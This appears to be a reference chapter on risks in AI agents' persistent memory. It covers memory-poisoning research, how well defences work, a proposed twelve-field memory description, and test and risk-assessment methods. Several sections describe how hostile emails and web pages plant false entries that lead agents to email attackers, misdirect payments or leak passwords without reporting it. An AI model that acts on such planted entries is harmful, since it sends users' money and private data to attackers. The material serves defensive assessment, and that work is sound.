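In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a report on companies that planted recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. The researchers call this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Pulipaka and colleagues cite the report as evidence that such attacks are practical. In their own tests, false memories that served commercial manipulation were among the easiest to get stored, and invented personal attributes were among the hardest.

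A planted recommendation is hard for a user to notice. Marta's supplier will eventually complain if her agent pays a stranger instead. But if the agent recommends a brand of varnish because it read on a web page that she prefers that brand, the answer just looks helpful. A company that plants recommendations also doesn't need a high success rate, because the same page can reach everyone who asks an assistant to read it.

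Dash and colleagues list further incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. However, evidence that someone planted an entry establishes only the first of the four steps. It doesn't show what share of users later got different answers, and the laboratory rates can't be used to estimate that share because they were measured on selected tasks.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 and Kimi K2.6 in 22. These tests show that the attack also works on real products, but they do not measure how often a new attempt would succeed, because the researchers chose cases that had already worked in the laboratory.

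### What the defences stop and what they cost

The table gives measured results for several defences. In the rows for Leong's experiments, an attack counts as successful if the agent emailed the attacker.

| Defence | Protection | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, a filter that uses a large model to check incoming text (Dash and colleagues) | caught 68% of attacks | flagged 1% of harmless text |
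| CommandSans, another filter (Dash and colleagues) | caught 52% | flagged 45% of harmless text |
| Optimised instructions not to save from outside content, Kimi K2.6 (Pulipaka and colleagues) | false preferences stored fell from 95% to 6%, but to only 65% against an adapted attack | the model still saved what users directly asked it to |
| Trust scores, GPT-4o-mini (Sunil and colleagues) | stored no poison | stored nothing at all |
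| Trust scores, Gemini 2.0 Flash (Sunil and colleagues) | let in 54 poisoned entries | rejected 69 of 151 candidates |
| A "not validated" label on recalled entries (Leong) | none: the attack worked in all 50 runs on each of two models | not measured |
| Removing the tool that recalls entries (Leong) | stopped the attack on 8 of 9 open-weight models | the agent can't use what it has saved |
| Removing unfamiliar addresses from recalled entries (Leong) | success fell from 100% to 0% on three models | genuine stored addresses disappear too |

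**Filtering what gets written.** Two of the filters that Leong tested could not catch the hostile documents because they inspected only the user's message. Two others read the documents but used a small classifier or a small language model, and removed nothing. Three much larger models were each given the main hostile document 50 times and flagged it every time. They raised no false alarms on 50 presentations of harmless documents. Because the test repeated a single attack, it is weak evidence that these models would catch a differently written one.

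Content that looks legitimate is harder to detect. An email with a supplier's new account number isn't suspicious in itself, because real suppliers change banks. PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable signs, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 43% of those that didn't. Retraining or adapting the filters to memory poisoning barely helped.

Dash and colleagues therefore recommend narrow rules about what an agent may store. Marta's software could refuse to save bank details from any email, however convincing. She would then have to enter a genuine change by hand. OpenClaw's lower storage rate supports their advice, although OpenClaw and HERMES differ in more than their write rules. Torres and colleagues combined a stricter write policy with a screen that checks each retrieved entry for hidden directives. They report that the combination greatly reduced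 the success of their email attacks, with little loss of usefulness in the agents.

Instructing the model takes fewer resources but is unreliable. Pulipaka and colleagues tested optimised instructions that reduced storage to almost nothing on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even against an attacker who adapted to them. Kimi K2.6 was far less consistent, as the table shows. They checked usefulness only with direct requests to save something, so the models may have stopped learning harmless facts from documents, even though a user might want them to.

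**Provenance.** Knowing where a memory entry came from helps only if something enforces a rule about it. Leong's label stated explicitly that a recalled entry had not been validated, but both GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini still followed the false rule. Leong then added a system instruction that memory was untrusted and that emails should go only to addresses the user had just given. GPT-5.1 obeyed this instruction in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini in none.

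Software can apply the rule without relying on the model. In another test, software deleted forwarding instructions from each recalled entry, along with any email address that was not in the user's current message. This stopped the attack on three models, but the software recognises addresses by their form, so an attacker could disguise one. It would also prevent the agent from using a colleague's address that the user had saved on purpose. With reliable records of where each address came from, the software could keep addresses that the user had entered and remove only those from outside documents.

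Sunil and colleagues' software gave each candidate memory entry a trust score between 0 and 1, based partly on a language model's assessment. It stored only high-scoring entries and was meant to lower their scores as they aged. With GPT-4o-mini, all 23 candidates scored 0.4 or less, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 82 candidates got a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned. Filtering at retrieval would not have helped, because nothing distinguished the poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones.

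The scores mostly reflected the model's confidence, and well-written lies made it confident. This happened even though the software could compare answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a deployed system could not do.

**Separate stores.** MINJA works only if the attacker and the victim share a memory. Giving each member of the hospital staff their own store would prevent the attack, but they would no longer benefit from each other's earlier questions. Separate stores would not have protected Marta, because her own agent wrote the false entry into her store.

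An agent that can't read its memory store can also find the false information again at its source, so cleaning a poisoned memory does little while the agent can still read that source. When Leong removed the recall tool from GPT-5.1 in the last session, it still emailed the attacker in 75% of runs, because it searched the document collection and found the false rule again. With the document search removed as well, it did so in none of 285 runs. The 75% comes from runs made while the memory tool had its bug, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the logs show that the agent went back to the documents.

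**Confirmation of actions.** None of these experiments measured how often a person would catch a poisoned action if the agent asked first. Leong's follow-up suggests that the question would need to list the email's recipients. The three models in the table never wrote to the attacker alone, but added the attacker's address to an email that also went to the right person. A user who saw only "Send the status email?" would have no reason to refuse, while a list of recipients would show the extra address.

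Dash and colleagues also tested attacks that take effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply, such as "yes", and that treat the reply as permission to save something. OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 68% of these cases and HERMES in 76%. A chat reply is a poor form of approval because the model interprets it alongside the hostile text. The payment software would be safer if it asked for approval in its own window and accepted only a click there.

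A useful question for the software to show Marta would be "Pay €2,400 to an account you have never paid before? The number comes from an email of 3 May." To show this, the software needs the entry's source and date. Marta will probably read the question if it appears only for new accounts, a few times a year, but she may soon click without looking if it appears for every payment.

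## What a complete memory description contains

Marta's misdirected payment had causes in several parts of her agent's memory, so reading a document about any one part would not have alerted her to the risk. A complete memory description covers all of these parts, as well as who shares the entries and what remains after a deletion.

Developers already write similar documents. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, set out a model's intended use, its performance for different groups and its known limitations. Data cards followed for datasets, while FactSheets and system cards cover the risks of deployed systems, according to *Knowledge Cards* (2026). *Policy Cards* (2025) argues that such documents explain how developers trained or tested a system, but not how it must behave in use. They also tend to describe the system at release, while an agent's memory keeps changing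 afterwards. Practitioners who took part in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) asked for an "agent card", similar to a nutrition label, that would show who owns the agent, which tools it uses, how autonomous it is, and whether it can reach only the data it needs. The paper does not list memory among the card's items.

### Twelve fields, filled in for one assistant

The twelve fields below are this reference's synthesis, and no standards body has adopted them. The example is an invented email and calendar assistant for a 40-person property management firm. The third column gives the kind of answer that might appear on a product page, and the fourth is the assistant's memory description.

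| Field | Question | Vague answer | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What does the agent need a memory for, and what should it not store? | "Helps you work smarter" | To draft emails and plan viewings and repairs. It should not store health or bank details |
| Stores | Where do entries and their copies end up, and in what format? | "Securely in the cloud" | One database in Frankfurt holds 40 private stores and one shared store, as text and embeddings. Copies go to nightly backups and the model provider's request log |
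| Scope | Who shares each store? | "Personalised for your team" | A private store serves one employee. All 40 employees' assistants use the shared store |
| Write path | What becomes an entry, from which sources, and who checks it? | "Learns from your activity" | After every email, a model extracts lasting facts and labels each one "private" or "firm". Nobody approves them. Each entry keeps the sender and date |
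| Read path | Which entries reach the model? | "Recalls what matters" | For each request, an embedding search of the employee's own store and the shared store returns the eight closest entries, with sender and date |
| Forgetting | What disappears without a request, and when? | "Keeps memories fresh" | A nightly job deletes private entries 90 days after a search last returned them, or after writing if none has. Shared entries have no expiry. Each request starts a new context, so there is no compaction |
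| Deletion | What does each control remove, and what remains? | "You control your data" | The delete button removes text and embedding at once. Backups keep them for 30 days, and the provider's log keeps requests for 30 days. After a restore, the software repeats later deletions. The email stays in the mailbox |
| Access | Who can read or change entries, and what can the agent do with them? | "Role-based access" | Employees can read, correct and delete their own entries. Everyone can read shared ones; only the office manager can correct or delete them. Two engineers at the developer can open the database. The assistant sends invitations by itself, but emails only after a click |
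| Logging | What can an investigator reconstruct? | "Comprehensive logs" | Entry number, account, operation and time for every write, search result, correction and deletion, for 180 days; no content |
| Defaults | What is on before anyone changes a setting? | "Fully customisable" | Both stores are on for everyone. Employees can switch off their private store; only the office manager can switch off the shared one |
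| Version and date | Which system does this describe, and from when? | "Updated regularly" | Assistant 4.2 with extraction prompt 17, from 1 October 2026; replaces the description of 3 June |
| Known gaps | What has nobody tested, and what lies outside the developer's control? | "AI can make mistakes" | Nobody has measured how often the model labels a private fact "firm". The assistant also writes to the office calendar, which everyone can read and where nothing expires |

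Most of the vague answers are true of this assistant but would be just as true of its competitors. A usable answer contains something that could turn out to be wrong, such as a number, a role or a list. If the developer doesn't know an answer, "unknown" is more useful than a blank, because a blank could also mean that the question doesn't apply.

Some consequences appear only when several fields are combined. Suppose a tenant, Mrs Adeyemi, writes on 2 March that she is in hospital and that the plumber should use the spare key. The model extracts "Mrs Adeyemi is in hospital" and labels it "private", and a search last returns the entry on 10 March. The nightly job deletes it 90 days later, on 8 June. The last backup containing it disappears around 8 July, 120 days after its last use. If the model had labelled it "firm", the entry would stay until the office manager noticed and deleted it. The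 entry should not exist, since the assistant's purpose excludes health details, but nothing in the write path enforces that rule.

The twelve answers are a summary, and the details belong in attachments. For the write path, the attachments would include the extraction prompt and the name of the model that runs it. For deletion, they need a line for each control. In ChatGPT, for example, users delete saved memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately, according to *Always-On Agents*.

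### What existing formats can hold

Several formats for storing or moving agent data could hold some of these answers. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes the most detailed one, PAMSPEC. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and this version expires on 20 January 2027. It is also unfinished; for instance, it lists seven standard types of entry in one passage and nine in another.

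PAMSPEC mainly covers individual entries. Each entry must carry its scope, its provenance, and the person or program responsible for it. It also has four separate states: whether it is currently in use, whether its content is available, whether it is due for deletion, and whether anyone has found support for it. Every change creates a new version and a log event.

If the property firm's assistant followed PAMSPEC, its searches would return nothing by default. The default search covers only "corroborated" entries, which are backed by supporting evidence or a review, and nobody reviews what the assistant extracts. The developer would have to add a review or declare a looser default, and an assessor would learn something useful from either choice.

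A deletion in PAMSPEC leaves a "tombstone", a final record without the content. This helps prove that the deletion happened, though it can reveal that there was something to delete. Infantado and Leroux state that deletion does not imply immediate removal from backups unless a policy requires it. A customer therefore could not learn about the 30 days from a claim that the assistant conforms to PAMSPEC.

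PAMSPEC's closest equivalent to a memory description is the "implementation report", which must name the parts of the specification that a system supports. It should also cover storage, authorisation, search indexes, export, deletion, test results and known deviations. Infantado and Leroux give these items only a short paragraph and no template.

The software company Letta introduced Agent File in April 2025 as a format for moving an agent from one system to another. Letta's *AgentFile (.af)* lists what the file contains, including the system prompt, the full message history, the tools with their code, and the memory blocks that always stay in the agent's context window. Letta claims that the file holds "all the state required to re-create the exact same agent", but the format does not yet support archival memory, the larger store that a Letta agent searches. If the property firm's assistant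 kept its entries there, an exported file would contain none of them.

An Agent File is a copy of an agent's data at one moment, with no fields for an entry's expiry, deletion or read permissions. It is also unsuitable for publication because the message history could contain what tenants wrote, even though Letta's software blanks out passwords and other secrets on export.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different makers give each other tasks. Each agent is described in an agent card, a file usually published at a fixed web address. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists every field of the card, including the agent's name, skills, version and login methods, and none concerns memory. The omission is deliberate. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so a client sees neither its tools nor its memory.

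A client that doesn't need the contents of another agent's memory may still need to know the rules for what it keeps and for how long. If a plumber's scheduling agent sends the assistant a message about a customer, the card doesn't show whether the assistant will remember it. The protocol also lets clients request a task's past messages, so the other agent's server may keep them, but the card has no field for how long.

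A developer could use the card's documentation link to point to a memory description. The card also allows extensions whose designers choose the parameters, so an extension could state the expiry period in a form that software can read. Other agents could act on the expiry period only if their programmers had added support for that extension.

| Field | PAMSPEC draft | Agent File | A2A agent card |
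|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | no | indirectly, in the system prompt | description and skills |
| Stores | in the implementation report | memory blocks and messages; no archival memory | no |
| Scope | yes, for every entry | no | no |
| Write path | source and author of each entry; no extraction rule | tools and system prompt | no |
| Read path | default filters and embedding model | embedding model, and which messages are in context | no |
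| Forgetting | current state of each entry | no | no |
| Deletion | yes, but backups depend on policy | no | no |
| Access | authorisation model, in the report | no | how clients log in |
| Logging | yes | message history only | no |
| Defaults | for searches | settings at export | no |
| Version and date | yes, for every entry | depends on how the developer files the exports | version, no date |
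| Known gaps | deviations, in the report | no | only through the documentation link |

Other Internet-Drafts are narrower. *Agent Persistent State Profile* (Gaikwad, 2026) defines fields for the storage beneath an agent, including the retention period, the erasure method and the maximum number of hours that erasure may take. The retention field takes only a whole number of days, so it could hold the assistant's "90" but not the event from which the days are counted. Backups may keep data past the erasure deadline, and Gaikwad leaves them to other policies.

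*Memory Interchange Bundle Format for AI Agents* (Minh, 2026) specifies an export file for memory entries. The format forbids software from silently decaying or deleting certain types of entry, including preferences, decisions and "pitfalls". This rule would protect a warning that nobody has needed for months. But the assistant's nightly job would break the rule whenever it removed an unused preference, even though a short expiry is often better for personal data.

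For the logging field, *Memory Projection Records* (2026) proposes a record of the exact fragments that software selected and delivered as context. The record does not establish that the model received or used them.

### Checking a description against behaviour

An assessor can test many of the assistant's answers with two test accounts and a few invented facts. They email the first account from an outside address, using an invented street name: "Between us, I'm leaving Quenby Lane in May to train as a falconer. By the way, the bins there now go out on Thursdays." The assistant should save the planned departure as private and the bin day for the whole firm.

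| Test | What the description predicts |
|---|---|
| Look for the two entries | the falconer is in the private store and the bins are in the shared one, each with sender and date |
| From the second account, ask about both facts, try to open the private entry by its number, and check the calendar | the bins turn up; the falconer doesn't |
| Save two more private facts, and trigger a search that returns one of them on day 60 | the untouched entry goes on day 90, the other on day 150 |
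| Delete the falconer entry with the button, search every store, and ask about it again | the entry and its embedding are gone; the email remains |
| Restore the last backup from before the deletion, in a separate copy of the system | the entry comes back, and the software deletes it again before anyone can log in |

The entry about the bins is a control. If the second account can't find it either, the search may be broken, and its failure to find the falconer isn't evidence of privacy. The test in the last row also depends on the answer about logging. The software can repeat deletions only while it has a record of them, so the log must be kept longer than the backups. The log is kept for 180 days, which is long enough.

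The assessor can run the third test without waiting five months if the developer provides a test system with an adjustable clock. PAMSPEC's evaluation profile already requires software to use a declared clock where a test specifies one. It also requires a label on everything written during a test, which would help the assessor remove the invented facts afterwards.

A deletion test needs a check before the deletion as well as after it. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes a test that is valid only if the entry existed before the operation and is gone or inactive afterwards. If several records support the same fact, all of them must be deleted before the tester can expect the agent not to recall it. For the assistant, making an entry inactive would not be enough, because its description says that deleted entries are removed.

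The assessor also has to search for more than the original sentence, because memory entries often paraphrase it. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 entries from 2,795 turns of conversation. The researchers also read the code of Mem0 2.2.1 and found that it copies the text of a deleted entry into a history table. An assessor who only questioned the agent could miss that copy.

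In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) show why questions are necessary too. They gave an agent an invented secret, deleted the original record, and compared the agent with an otherwise identical one that had never received the secret. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, one question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two thirds of cases. The other agent never produced it.

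In another test, the complete secret was no longer in memory, so a text search for it would have found nothing. Its parts were still there, however, and the rule for combining them was public. Three small models reconstructed the secret exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. These rates come from tests designed to leave traces, so they don't predict how often a commercial agent would reveal a deleted fact.

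Deletion by chat needs a separate test if an agent offers it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) examines whether memory systems remove information after a request in plain language. A-MEM can overwrite a note in response but cannot delete it. Requests to replace a fact almost always succeeded, but most of the information that users asked it to delete remained. In its description, the property firm promises only what the button will do, so an employee who types "forget that" has no assurance that the agent will delete anything.

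Because a model's answers vary, one clean result from the second account is weak evidence. If the assistant leaks the private fact with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a leak probability of p = 0.095 per attempt, the chance of seeing no leaks in n = 30 attempts is about 5%. Thirty clean attempts are therefore compatible with a leak rate of almost 10%, and it takes about 300 clean attempts to lower that limit to 1%. Searching the stores directly avoids this problem but requires access that customers seldom have.

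### Objections to writing it down

A description can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the extraction prompt, and an outdated one may do more harm than none if an assessor relies on it. At each release, software can fill in some answers from the system's settings, such as the expiry period and the number of entries a search returns. The developer can also block any release whose description has an old version number, and rerun the tests with invented facts. These steps don't catch everything; researchers found Mem0's history table, for example, by reading the code. The language model's supplier may also change the model without notice, so the description should list the changes that invalidate the description.

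Small developers may find the work a burden, and experience with model cards suggests that many would skip the hardest parts. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a large study by Liang and colleagues (2024), which found that the cards' sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. However, the assistant's whole description takes about 300 words. Much of the information comes from the makers of the memory software and the hosting company, who could each write their part once for all their customers. A developer who can't find out where backups go has a problem whether or not they document it. The tests take the most work, and a small developer could reasonably begin by testing deletion and access between accounts, and list the rest as known gaps.

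Publishing the write path could also help attackers. The assistant's description reveals that any email can create an entry and that nobody approves it. An attacker could guess this or find out by sending a few emails, but more specific details are worth protecting. Yang and colleagues' attack on Letta worked far better with refined wording, and the full extraction prompt and exact filter rules would make such refinement easier. The public version can omit the prompt and rules, but customers can't protect themselves from a weakness that is hidden from them.

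The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't verify much of a memory description. *Always-On Agents* cites research by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which a dishonest provider could pass a check that training data had been removed from a model's weights while secretly keeping the data. An operator could keep a hidden copy of memory entries in the same way. Tests are good at finding mistakes but poor at detecting this kind of deliberate concealment.

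A precise statement is still useful because a customer can put it in a contract and a former employee or a court can show that it was false, which they couldn't do with a phrase as vague as "keeps memories fresh". Each answer should also state its evidence, for example "developer's statement" or "tested by an outside assessor on 12 October", so that readers don't mistake a developer's claim for a test result.

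### Public, customer and auditor versions

Different readers need different amounts of detail. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, agent cards help executives understand ownership and overall risk, while builders and security staff use the cards' finer details for technical assessments. Similarly, A2A already lets an agent offer an extended card to clients that have logged in.

The public version of a memory description should briefly answer all twelve questions. It matters most to people without an account, such as Mrs Adeyemi. She never chose to use the assistant, but she should be able to learn that it extracts facts from her emails, who can see those facts and how long they are kept.

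The customer version adds what the firm needs to run the assistant, including its own settings, the names of outside companies that hold copies, test results, and any weakness the firm can work around. If the developer knows that private facts sometimes end up in the shared store, the office manager needs to know too, so that she can review the store.

The auditor's version contains the extraction prompt, the filter rules, the full test records and the weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. It should come with access to the code and a test system, under a duty of confidentiality.

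All three versions should carry the same version number and date, and a shorter one may omit details as long as it doesn't contradict the others. For example, the public page should not say "Memories expire after 90 days", because that is false for everything in the shared store.

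## Using the description to assess risk

The twelve answers about the property firm's assistant show how its memory works. An assessor can use them to judge what might go wrong, how much harm it could do and whether the firm should accept the risk:

1. List what could go wrong for each field.
2. Estimate how likely each failure is, and note where the estimate comes from.
3. Estimate its reach, which depends on how many people and agents share the entry, how long it lasts and what the agent can do with it.
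4. Examine the controls that could prevent the failure, reveal it or limit the damage.
5. Test the failures and controls that matter most.
6. Record the remaining risk and who accepts it.
7. Name the changes that would require a new assessment.

These steps are a synthesis, not an official standard. The factors in step 3 resemble those in Singapore's guidance for organisations, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework links risk to the range of an agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and how independently the agent acts.

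### Failures to look for

| Field | What could go wrong with the firm's assistant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | the model saves health or bank details that the assistant doesn't need |
| Stores | someone breaks into the model provider's request log, which contains entries |
| Scope | one false shared entry misleads all 40 employees |
| Write path | a stranger's email becomes an entry without anyone's approval |
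| Read path | the eight closest entries leave out the one that matters |
| Forgetting | a false shared entry never expires, while a rarely used warning does |
| Deletion | a reply quotes the old email, and the model extracts the deleted fact again |
| Access | the assistant sends an invitation to the wrong person |
| Logging | a mistake comes to light after 180 days, when the log has gone |
| Defaults | a new employee doesn't know that the private store is on |
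| Version and date | the developer changes the extraction prompt, and the old test results no longer apply |
| Known gaps | a private fact reaches the office calendar |

Most of these need only a few words in the assessment. The assessor should spend more time on failures that are likely, affect many people or lead to an action that nobody can undo. Listing every way an entry can arise helps the assessor examine the write path. Dash and colleagues distinguish four: an explicit instruction to save something, a standing rule about what to save, compaction, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable skill. The firm's assistant has only a standing rule, which a model applies to every email.

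### One false entry in two stores

Suppose Hanna, an employee, gets an email from a man who claims to work for Brightwell Safety. He writes that Brightwell now attends every viewing and repair in the firm's buildings, and gives an address for the invitations. None of this is true. If the assistant saves the claim and acts on it, a stranger will receive tenants' names, flat numbers and the times when a flat will be empty. The assistant sends invitations without needing anyone's approval.

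The probabilities in this example are illustrative. The model saves the claim with probability 0.5, and labels 70% of such entries "private" and 30% "firm". Each employee arranges one visit a week. A search for a visit returns the entry with probability 0.5, and the assistant then invites the stranger with probability 0.2, so each visit has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of a misdirected invitation. Nobody notices the problem for a year.

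In Hanna's private store, the entry should expire after 90 days, but every search that returns it restarts the 90 days. It would expire only if twelve weekly searches in a row missed it, which has a probability of 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000. In practice, her weekly visits keep it in the store all year. In the shared store, the entry has no expiry time and can affect 40 × 52 = 2,080 visits instead of 52.

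The firm is now considering two changes. Private entries would expire 90 days after they are written, no matter how often a search returns them. Shared entries would take effect only after the office manager confirms them, and the software would discard any that she rejects. Suppose she confirms one in ten false claims.

| Store and rule | Chance that the claim ends up there | Visits it can affect in a year | Expected misdirected invitations |
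|---|---|---|---|
| Private, expiry 90 days after last use | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 52 | 1.8 |
| Shared, no confirmation | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 2,080 | 31.2 |
| Private, expiry 90 days after writing | 0.35 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Shared, with confirmation | 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 | 2,080 | 3.1 |

The last column is the product of the two columns before it and 0.1. One hostile email leads to an average of 33.0 misdirected invitations a year under the present rules and 3.5 after the changes, a fall of 89% that is nearly all due to confirmation.

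The estimate that the changes remove 89% of the expected harm is more reliable than the totals, because the probability that the model saves the claim multiplies both totals equally. The percentage would be the same whether that probability were 0.1 or 0.9. It depends mainly on how often the model labels such claims "firm" and how often the office manager confirms them by mistake, so an assessor with little time should measure those two rates first.

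The office manager's error rate is also the easiest to underestimate. If the model proposes two shared entries per employee each day, she has 80 to check and may soon approve them without reading them. If she confirms half of the false claims instead of a tenth, the expected total rises from 3.5 to 16.0. IMDA recommends watching how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If the manager approves every entry within two seconds, the firm shouldn't count her approval as a control.

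The new expiry rule works better against honest mistakes than against an attacker, who can send the email again every 90 days. Four emails a year would lead to about 4 × 0.42 = 1.7 misdirected invitations through the private store, almost as many as one email does now. The stranger can also reply to a misdirected invitation, and the model can extract the same claim from his reply.

Another control would work for both stores. The software could ask employees to confirm their first invitation to any new outside address before sending it. If employees rejected half of these, the expected total would fall from 3.5 to about 1.8. The firm would also keep all its useful memories, whereas the 90-day limit deletes true entries that employees need every week.

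The record of the remaining risk could read: "Each hostile outside email with false contact details leads to an estimated 3.5 misdirected invitations per year, based on assumed rates. The managing director accepts this risk until 1 April 2027, provided that the developer measures the labelling rate by December."

### A leak and a lost instruction

The note that Mrs Adeyemi is in hospital becomes a leak if the model labels it "firm". Suppose employees receive a total of 20 emails a month about tenants' health, and the model saves a fact from each and wrongly labels 5% of these facts "firm". Twelve health facts a year would then enter the shared store, where all 40 employees can find them. If the office manager wrongly confirms a tenth of those, about one a year gets through.

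However, she has to read all twelve to reject them, so the control discloses each fact to one more person. It would be better to stop the model from saving health details at all. An assessor can send invented health facts from a test address and record how many the model saves and under which labels.

To assess the risk of a lost instruction, suppose a tenant, Ms Laurent, writes to Jonas on 15 October and asks him never to put her name in an invitation, because her former partner works for the gardening company. The assistant saves this in Jonas's private store. Jonas arranges a repair visit at her flat on the first of every month. Under the present rule, the instruction stays as long as a search returns it at least once every 90 days. Under the proposed rule, it expires on 13 January, so nine of the next twelve visits take place without it. The proposed rule would therefore make this risk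 much worse, although it limits the false Brightwell entry.

Expiry, like compaction, can lose an instruction. Pinning would help in both cases because the software would add pinned instructions to every request. Only employees should be able to pin an instruction. Otherwise, whoever sends the next email from "Brightwell" could ask the agent to pin one.

### Why an empty memory is a poor test

Immediately after installation, the assistant can't confuse two tenants or apply an outdated address, because its memory is empty. An assessor who tests only this state will miss both failures. Such a test can also overstate risk, since Sunil and colleagues' attack worked far better on an empty memory than on one with a few harmless entries.

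*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how ordinary use affects an agent's safety when nobody attacks it. In one example, an AI office assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a diabetic patient. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant copies the first patient's details into its reply.

The researchers replayed about 4,000 invented messages to each of two assistants, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. After every 200 messages, they tested the model on the same 40 requests, both with a copy of the memory and without any memory. They counted a failure only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from a retrieved memory entry.

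Failures generally became more common as the memory filled. They reached about 30% to 50% of requests in memory systems that search widely and keep entries for a long time, but stayed at roughly 10% to 20% in a system that favours recent entries. The firm's assistant searches by meaning and ignores age, so it resembles the systems whose results got worse.

These rates don't show how often an ordinary user would see a failure, because one of the two test sets contains only requests on which at least one memory system had failed in a pilot run. A random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The judge was a language model, which agreed with human annotators in about 91% of cases.

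Al-Tawaha and colleagues also ran an agent with memory on one mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its violations accumulated over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. Without this comparison, the researchers would have wrongly attributed part of the increase to memory.

The same thing happened with agents that work on a developer's computer. Each agent had saved a note about a routine task, and following the note could expose a password. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes, exposures became more frequent in all seven combinations of model and platform. No agent reported a problem. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in 10% of tasks on one platform and 30% on another.

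### Four test conditions

The assessor should put the same requests to the assistant under each of the four conditions below.

| Condition | Set-up for the firm's assistant | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | both stores off, and no access to files or calendar notes from earlier sessions | failures that come from the model or the request |
| Memory empty | both stores on, with nothing in them | whether one email can create an entry, and under which label |
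| Ordinary history | six months of invented but realistic emails, including corrections, similar names and old addresses | leaks, outdated facts and lost instructions |
| Hostile entries | the same history, plus false claims | whether false claims survive, come back and lead to actions |

Testing an agent with "memory off" requires care because the agent can keep notes elsewhere. In some of its tests, *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) switches off the agent's built-in memory tools and tells the agent not to use workspace files as a substitute. Blocking access to those files would be safer than relying on an instruction.

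The assessor should build the ordinary history by sending the emails through the assistant's own write path. Writing tidy entries straight into the database skips the extraction, labelling and merging that cause many of the errors. Yang and colleagues filled their memories through the write path and, at the end, also asked a question about the old conversations, which shows whether the memory is still useful.

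Some hostile claims should arrive by email, to test the whole path from message to action. Others should be placed directly in the store. These test only retrieval and action, but they show what would happen if a new attack got past the write path. Some of the claims should also support each other. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes cases in which several sources endorse the same bad advice, and adds user feedback that rewards risky behaviour. In the firm's test, three different senders could mention Brightwell, and Hanna could thank the assistant for inviting them.

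Each condition needs two kinds of run. In the first, the assessor puts every request to a fresh copy of the memory, so that one test can't alter the next. This isolates the effect of the memory's contents. In the second, the assistant works through many sessions, and whatever it saves or breaks carries over. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* uses the second design and does not repair anything after a failed task, so a later task may fail because an earlier one deleted something it needed. For the firm's assistant, the second run should use an adjustable clock and extend beyond day 90, because the expiry rule has no effect before then.

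The assessor should report results separately for each risk. *MemRiskBench* (2026), which has 120 scripted episodes in five categories of memory risk, criticises evaluations that report only an overall score. It also warns that testing a random fifth of the cases to save money tends to drop the rare, severe ones.

Controls need to be tested under the same conditions, because they can do harm. On the five small models in *MemRiskBench*, standard filtering of retrieved entries gave worse results than no filtering. A monitor built by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, which examines the request and the retrieved entries before the model answers, did better. It caught 97% of failures at the medical practice and 98% at the registrar. Its other scores imply that roughly half or more of its alarms were false, so a firm that sent every alarm to a person would create another approval queue.

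### OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT Agent without memory

The simplest way to limit memory risks is to leave memory out. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory in July 2025 because of the risk that prompt injections would try to extract data from memory (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). OpenAI added that it might revisit the decision.

The system card shows why OpenAI might have worried. In one test, attackers tried to get the agent to fetch sensitive information and send it to them. The model resisted 67% of these attacks, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, running on the o3 model. When the information was already in the conversation, the model resisted 78%, compared with 80% for Operator. These results cover the model alone, without the filters and confirmations around it. A store of memories would have given attackers more information to steal when the model failed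 to resist.

ChatGPT agent kept some information even with memory off. According to OpenAI's help page, cookies persisted between sessions, so the agent could still be logged in to a website from an earlier task. Chats, browsing history and screenshots stayed in the user's account until the user deleted them. An assessor who took "memory disabled" to mean that nothing persisted would have overlooked the logins.

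ChatGPT agent is no longer available, and OpenAI now directs users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI does not say on the help page whether it ever switched memory on for the old agent. Its newer products make more use of memory. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that have memory and that a whole team can share. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists memory sources including past chats, saved memories, files and, on some plans, connected apps such as Gmail.

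An assessment of the 2025 agent therefore can't support a decision about its successors. *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks*, a rating by the security vendor Adversa AI, gives memory a low score of 1 out of 4 and cites the statement about the launch. The score may have been right in July 2025, but a company that applied it to a shared workspace agent would be relying on a fact about a different product.

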